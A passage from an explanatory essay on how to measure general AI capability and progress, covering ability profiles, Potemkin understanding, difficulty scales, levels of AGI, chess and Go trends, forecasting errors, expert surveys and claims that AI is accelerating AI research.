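| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, because it keeps nothing between conversations unless other software saves it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such gaps, for example by giving a model a very long input to compensate for its lack of lasting memory. GPT-5 is over a year old, and newer models would probably do better on at least reasoning, given their ARC-AGI results.

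Deep Blue would score close to 0% because chess isn't on the list. Watson might earn a few points for general knowledge. These results are sensible, and the profile also shows what a system lacks, which a single ability score can't.

The total is easier to criticise. Adding up the scores for the ten abilities assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, but an employer would have to explain the job to it again every day. Fares Fourati proposed a stricter calculation in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which penalises uneven profiles and gives GPT-5 about 24%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because it scores zero on one ability. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, and the test results don't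 show that hearing should count as much as reasoning.

### Are human tests valid for machines?

Psychologists can test people with a small sample of questions because human abilities come in familiar combinations. Someone who can explain a rule, for example, can usually apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues found that language models often explain a rule correctly but fail to apply it. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. Asking only for the explanation would have been misleading about GPT-4o's ability to write verse, although a teacher could learn something about a student's ability that way.

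Jo and Wilson describe several other ways in which human tests depend on human psychology. Some tests order skills so that evidence of an advanced skill raises the estimate for the simpler skills people must learn first, but a language model may have the advanced skill and lack a simpler one. Other tests use response time, since a person who answers slowly usually finds the question hard. A model's delay may instead come from a busy server or a slow network connection. This is a problem for the speed score in Hendrycks's profile, which partly measures the hardware a company has chosen.

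Hendrycks's approach can be partly defended because a checklist of human abilities tests each one separately, so it doesn't require that they go together in machines. It could show that a model was excellent at mathematics and had no lasting memory. But the same difficulty arises within each ability. Nobody can test all of visual processing, so the testers choose some tasks and assume that a model that does well on these would do well on others. Experience with people supports that assumption, but it may be wrong for a model.

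Abilities can be uneven even within one job. At OpenAI, the agents that were good at monitoring training runs succeeded at only 35% of the tasks that involved launching them. A human researcher who could monitor runs could probably learn to launch them quickly. Jo and Wilson recommend adapting tests designed for humans instead of abandoning them. Their score includes separate terms for the wording of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding text. They also suggest that the amount of computation a reasoning model uses on a question could replace response time, because the model can use more on harder questions. These changes would make measurements more reliable, but testers would still have to sample many more kinds of task than they do for people.

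### Predicting success on new tasks

Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested whether results on some tasks could predict results on others. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), they defined 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or keeping track of a long text. They used a language model to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. They estimated each tested model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it had a 50% chance of success.

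Suppose a model has an ability of 4.5 for science knowledge and 3 for reasoning. It should usually succeed on a medical question that demands 4 for knowledge and 2 for reasoning, but fail on a puzzle that demands 5 for reasoning and no knowledge. An average benchmark score would not distinguish the two cases. Item response theory can estimate a question's difficulty from models' results, but these scales also describe why the question is difficult, so researchers can apply them to questions that no model has tried.

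The ratings also showed that some benchmarks do not measure what their makers intended. One test of logical reasoning, taken from civil service examinations, also required specialist knowledge, so a model could fail it without being bad at logic.

Microsoft, where some of the work took place, reported that the method predicted success or failure on individual questions with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to judge alone, because if a model gets 80% of questions right, always predicting success is 80% accurate. The researchers found that their method did better than other trained predictors, especially on kinds of task that were absent from its training data.

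Deep Blue shows how the method could go wrong. If a rater judged that a difficult chess position demands a lot of planning, Deep Blue's victories would give it a high score for planning ability. The scales would predict that it could also plan a journey or a research project. It would fail at both, which would show that its skill did not transfer. Watson's success on factual questions would similarly overstate its abilities. The predictions work better for a language model because the same model can at least attempt all the tasks.

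It is less certain that the approach suits agents that work for hours. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on separate questions, but an agent can fail because of one bad decision that a rating of the whole task would not reveal. The rating model can also make mistakes, though serious errors would lead to poor predictions, so testers can discover when the scales are wrong. That is an advantage over a profile that takes its categories from human psychology.

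### Levels of skill and breadth

Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a simpler classification in *Levels of AGI* (2023). It keeps a system's level of performance separate from its breadth, and it is one of the few proposals that explicitly place both IBM machines:

| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
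| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Watson | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | spelling and grammar checkers | none |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
| Superhuman | better than everyone | Stockfish | none |

The table shows that Deep Blue could be far more skilled than ChatGPT but far less general. However, the placements depend on how one defines the task. Watson beat two of the best *Jeopardy!* players, which could put it at the virtuoso level for that quiz, but it belongs lower if the task is answering questions in general.

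To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues did not give a complete list of these tasks. They argued that any list should grow as people think of new tasks, so that developers could not design a system around a fixed list. This makes the classification flexible, but two people can use different lists and reach different conclusions about the same model.

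This makes current models difficult to place. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, so most of its work on those paid projects fell short of what a professional had delivered. If the list consisted of such projects, Fable 5.2 would not yet be competent in general, though it would do much better on a list of examination questions.

The disagreement over Astra has a similar source. According to Live Science, Greg Brockman said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this model. ARC Prize requires more for AGI. A system must be able to learn any skill a person can, and as efficiently as a person can. Astra learns ARC's games as efficiently as a person, but a set of small games can't show whether it could learn any skill a person can.

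## Has progress become faster, and did forecasters expect it?

Chess programs improved at a fairly steady rate for half a century, before and after Deep Blue. The recent speed-up appears in measures whose data start with language models, and its size depends on the starting year. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress since 1997, although IBM expected far too much of Watson. Forecasters now disagree about whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

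### The pace of chess and Go

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace found that the best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. At that rate, each year's best program would score about 57% of the points against the previous year's. She thought faster hardware had produced roughly half of the gain, though the evidence was noisy.

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, later looked for sudden jumps in *Historic trends in chess AI*, measuring each one in years of ordinary progress. Between 1984 and 2018, the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list never jumped by ten years' worth or more. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress. The Swedish testers had switched to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, came out. The average program on the list gained 120 points, which suggests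 that the faster computers contributed, but Grace found large jumps at about the same time on two rival lists that had not changed their hardware, so much of the jump came from the new program.

Deep Blue isn't on the Swedish list, which covers only programs on standard computers. The top program on the list at the end of 1997 was rated about 2420. Deep Blue performed at about 2860, some 440 points higher, which is equal to nine years of progress at the usual rate for ordinary computers. IBM achieved this lead largely by building 480 special chips. A fairer comparison is with the team's earlier machine, Deep Thought, which performed at about 2550 over 25 games in 1988 and 1989. Deep Blue improved on that by 310 points in about eight years, or slightly under 40 points a year. These ratings come from different scales, and Deep Blue's could be off by 200 points, but it appears to have been on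 trend for its own line of machines.

Go programs improved less smoothly. A weaker Go player may place extra stones on the board before the game starts, so players often measure differences in strength in stones. Grace found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, but in bursts. In a series of prize matches against strong teenage players, the handicap programs needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in another three years.

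DeepMind reported that a single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. The Elo formula converts that result into a lead of about 1,080 points, although the estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single loss. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* contrasts AlphaGo's rise "out of nowhere" with Deep Blue's widely expected win.

More hardware helped AlphaGo in the match against Lee Sedol. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) estimates that AlphaGo's processors were 100 times better than Deep Blue's and that it used about 75 times as many. The figure of 75 appears to leave out Deep Blue's chess chips.

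### From beginner to champion

Another way to compare eras is to count the years machines took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. The count is 49 years for chess (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020) and more than 30 for Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). It is only three for classifying photographs (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

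A similar count can be made for GPQA, a recent set of graduate-level science questions. David Rein and colleagues reported in 2023 that skilled people from other fields got 34% right even with web access, while specialists got 65%. GPT-4, released in March 2023, got 39%. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 got about 77% on a subset of the questions, compared with 70% for specialists it recruited.

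| Task | Passed beginners | Passed the best or trained people | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| Labelling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |
| Graduate science questions | 2023 | 2024 | 1.5 |

Much of this apparent acceleration arises because "beginner" and "best" mean different things in each row. A chess beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest human rating in 2006 was 2851, held by the best of many millions of players. For photographs, the beginners were five people, including the researchers, who got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The top human score, 94.9%, came from one person who had practised on a few hundred pictures. Nobody trains from childhood to label photographs, so a champion's score is unknown.

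The widths of these ranges can be roughly compared by converting both to Elo points. Going from 81% to 94.9% raises the log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)), from 1.45 to 2.92. One unit of log-odds corresponds to 174 Elo points, so the range for photographs is about 256 points wide, compared with about 2,050 for chess. Chess programs gaining 50 points a year would cross 256 points in about five years. The comparison assumes that a unit means the same thing in both tasks, which is doubtful, but the narrower range could explain most of the difference between 49 years for chess and three for photographs.

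The comparison also depends on the starting date. The first complete chess program seems to have played like a human beginner straight away, whereas image classifiers needed at least 14 years to reach that level. Counting from an early success in 1998, image recognition took 17 years, until 2015, while Go took 49 years from its first program in 1968. Image recognition was still faster, but by a factor of about three instead of more than ten.

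The end dates are judgements as well. AI Impacts does not use 1997 for chess, because winning one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue had a higher rating than Kasparov. Counting the match would shorten the interval to 40 years. For Go, Grace relies on two results from 2017. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May, and a new version in October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Under the Elo formula, the odds multiply:

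odds of October version against Ke = (89/11) × odds of May version against Ke

If the May version could win just over 11% of its games against him, the October version would win more than half.

AlexNet's famous 2012 result can look modest beside the earlier trend in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that it did not represent more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The best error rate had fallen from about 28% to 26% the year before, and AlexNet reduced it to about 16%, which is roughly four years of progress at that pace. However, two contests are a weak basis for a trend, and AlexNet mattered more for the method it introduced than for the size of its lead.

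### How the starting year changes the answer

The table below shows the average yearly gain at chess and at quiz questions from different starting years. The chess figures use the best rating on the Swedish list and end in July 2020, when that rating was 3558. The quiz figures end in 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95% on *Jeopardy!* clues. They use the same scale as the figures for photographs, on which a rise from 50% to 73% is one unit.

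| Starting year | Chess, Elo points a year | Quiz questions, units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 54 | |
| 1997 | 51 | |
| 2007 | | 0.25 |
| 2011 | 40 | 0.12 |
| 2019 | about 30 | 0.87 |

Chess progress looks slower when it is measured from a later date, though the last figure covers only about a year. The Swedish list shows no progress between 2008 and 2012.

The order changes for quiz questions. IBM raised accuracy from PIQUANT's 13% in 2007 to Watson's 75.4% in 2011, a gain of about 0.76 units a year. The rise from Watson to Opus 4.8 was smaller on this scale and took 15 years. The 2019 figure of 0.87 is only a rough guide because it starts from GPT-2, which correctly answered 4.1% of a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Those questions differ from *Jeopardy!* clues, and nobody had trained GPT-2 to answer them.

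A comparison that starts in 2019 therefore measures how quickly a new kind of machine improved from almost nothing, and leaves out Watson, which had been far better at quizzes eight years earlier. The same caution applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons, which suggest that progress has been faster since about 2024 but can't show whether it has been faster in the 2020s than in the 1990s. The clear change since 2019 is that one model improves at many tasks at once, which chess and quiz scores can't measure.

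### What people expected after Deep Blue and Watson

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, George Johnson's New York Times article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast in Princeton, as saying that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". Hut added that a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years later, and Johnson reported in 2016 that Hut admitted he had been "way off".

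Specialists made the same mistake. David Levy, a chess master who has written about computer games since the 1960s, had predicted that a program would first beat a reigning chess champion in 1997. He conceded in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that his prediction for Go was about 2035. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), experts in computer games still thought that grandmaster-level Go was at least ten years away when AlphaGo appeared. In *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*, Oremus (2016) cites a Wired article from May 2014 in which Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that reaching that level would take another ten years.

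Levy had two good reasons for the date he predicted. Go offers 361 possible first moves and chess only 20, so searching ahead is much harder. Strong Go players also often can't explain why one position is better than another, so programmers had no explanation to turn into code. But AlphaGo's neural networks learned from games how to judge positions. The forecasters had assumed that programmers would have to write this knowledge into future programs by hand, as they had for Deep Blue.

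Johnson was also wrong about what the victory would mean. In 1997 he had written that a machine beating a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". By 2016 he had changed his mind. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him that AlphaGo could not generalise even to a similar game with different rules.

People expected too much of Watson. In February 2011, IBM and the speech-recognition company Nuance said they expected to sell their first medical products based on it within 18 to 24 months. In January 2014, The Wall Street Journal reported that Virginia Rometty, IBM's chief executive since 2012, hoped Watson would bring in $10 billion a year within a decade. Watson had earned less than $100 million in its first three years. Before that decade ended, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and software.

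Some researchers thought that progress in other fields was running out. Grace's 2013 report quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who said that programs for vision and language tended to plateau well below human ability, after which improvement was extremely slow. It also reports that Roger Moore, a speech researcher, expected transcription of conversations to level off with 20% to 50% of the words wrong. Four years after Moore's forecast, Microsoft announced an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of telephone calls, about the same as that of professional transcribers. Davis and Moore had described the methods of their time accurately, but neural networks were about to replace those methods.

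### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2012, several surveys have asked AI experts when machines will be able to do most or all human work. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts has since surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its latest survey, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024.

| Answers from | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
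|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 170 | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | | 2042 |

The expected date appears to get later after 2013 and then earlier. The first shift is probably due to a difference in the survey questions. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could carry out "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts asked when unaided machines could do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much harder. The surveys also asked different people, and some of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence.

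The changes since 2016 are more informative because the later surveys asked similar groups a similar question. The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-3, then moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT's release. Careful forecasters already allow for the progress they expect, so they should sometimes move their dates later and sometimes earlier. Two large revisions in the same direction suggest that researchers had been underestimating progress, though they could also be chance.

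The wording of a question can change forecasts more than several years of news does. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer about tasks. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps thinking of surgeons or teachers reminds people of difficulties they overlook when asked about tasks. Researchers' answers also implied later dates when they were asked for the probability by a fixed year than when they were asked for the year that matched a fixed probability.

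In their forecasts for particular tasks, researchers surveyed in 2016 were too cautious about language and too hopeful about physical work. They expected AI to write a good high-school essay in about ten years and simple computer programs in about eight, but language models could do both by the end of 2022. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within six years, and robots still can't do it reliably in unfamiliar places.

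Professional forecasters have made similar errors. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, had forecasters predict AI test scores a year ahead. They expected the best result on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, to rise from 7% to 13%, but it reached 50%. They were closer on a test with deliberately distorted images, where they expected 70% and the result was 67%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

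### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI can do AI research, progress could accelerate, because better models could produce still better ones sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its programs in May 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

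These are the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. They also measure the share of work AI does, not how much faster research gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true gain could be smaller, because people still check the work and experiments need scarce computing time, or larger, if agents also speed up the work that people lead. A 35% speed-up would raise a gain of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index to about 19, roughly the pace of the past 15 months. But more computation could have produced the same increase, and the recent pace is a rough estimate.

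Ramez Naam doubts that AI progress has accelerated. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat. The 80% time horizon calculated from OpenAI's figures hardly changed between March and October, but the 50% horizon more than doubled.

Gary Marcus disputes the claim that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence. He could be right even if progress is accelerating, because a system can improve quickly and remain unreliable. Yann LeCun, who helped to develop modern neural networks, said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy. Rapid gains on mathematics and programming tests don't refute him, because his claim is about what such models can eventually reach.

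In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected AGI by 2050 if it arrives before 2100, and gave an 80% chance that it will. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%. The survey's definition is demanding, since AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to expect higher benchmark scores than the panel does, but a weaker reason to move the 2050 date much earlier, because models have often reached near-maximum scores on a test without being able to do the corresponding job. The panel may have underestimated scores while correctly judging the gap between scoring well on a test and doing the job.

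Better evidence could favour one side in the next few years. Anthropic and OpenAI would have a strong case if models improved faster on a fixed set of tests while the companies' spending on research computing grew no faster than before. Independent researchers would also have to accept studies produced by agents, unlike the authors who rejected both results in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues. Naam would be right if AI did a growing share of research and the yearly gain on such tests stayed the same.

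To answer Marcus's objection, the length of real work tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time would have to grow from minutes to hours. That measure is more relevant to his objection than any record at 50%. A robot controlled by a language model would count against LeCun's claim if it learned housework from a few demonstrations. A system of another design would support his claim if it learned housework with far less data than any language model.
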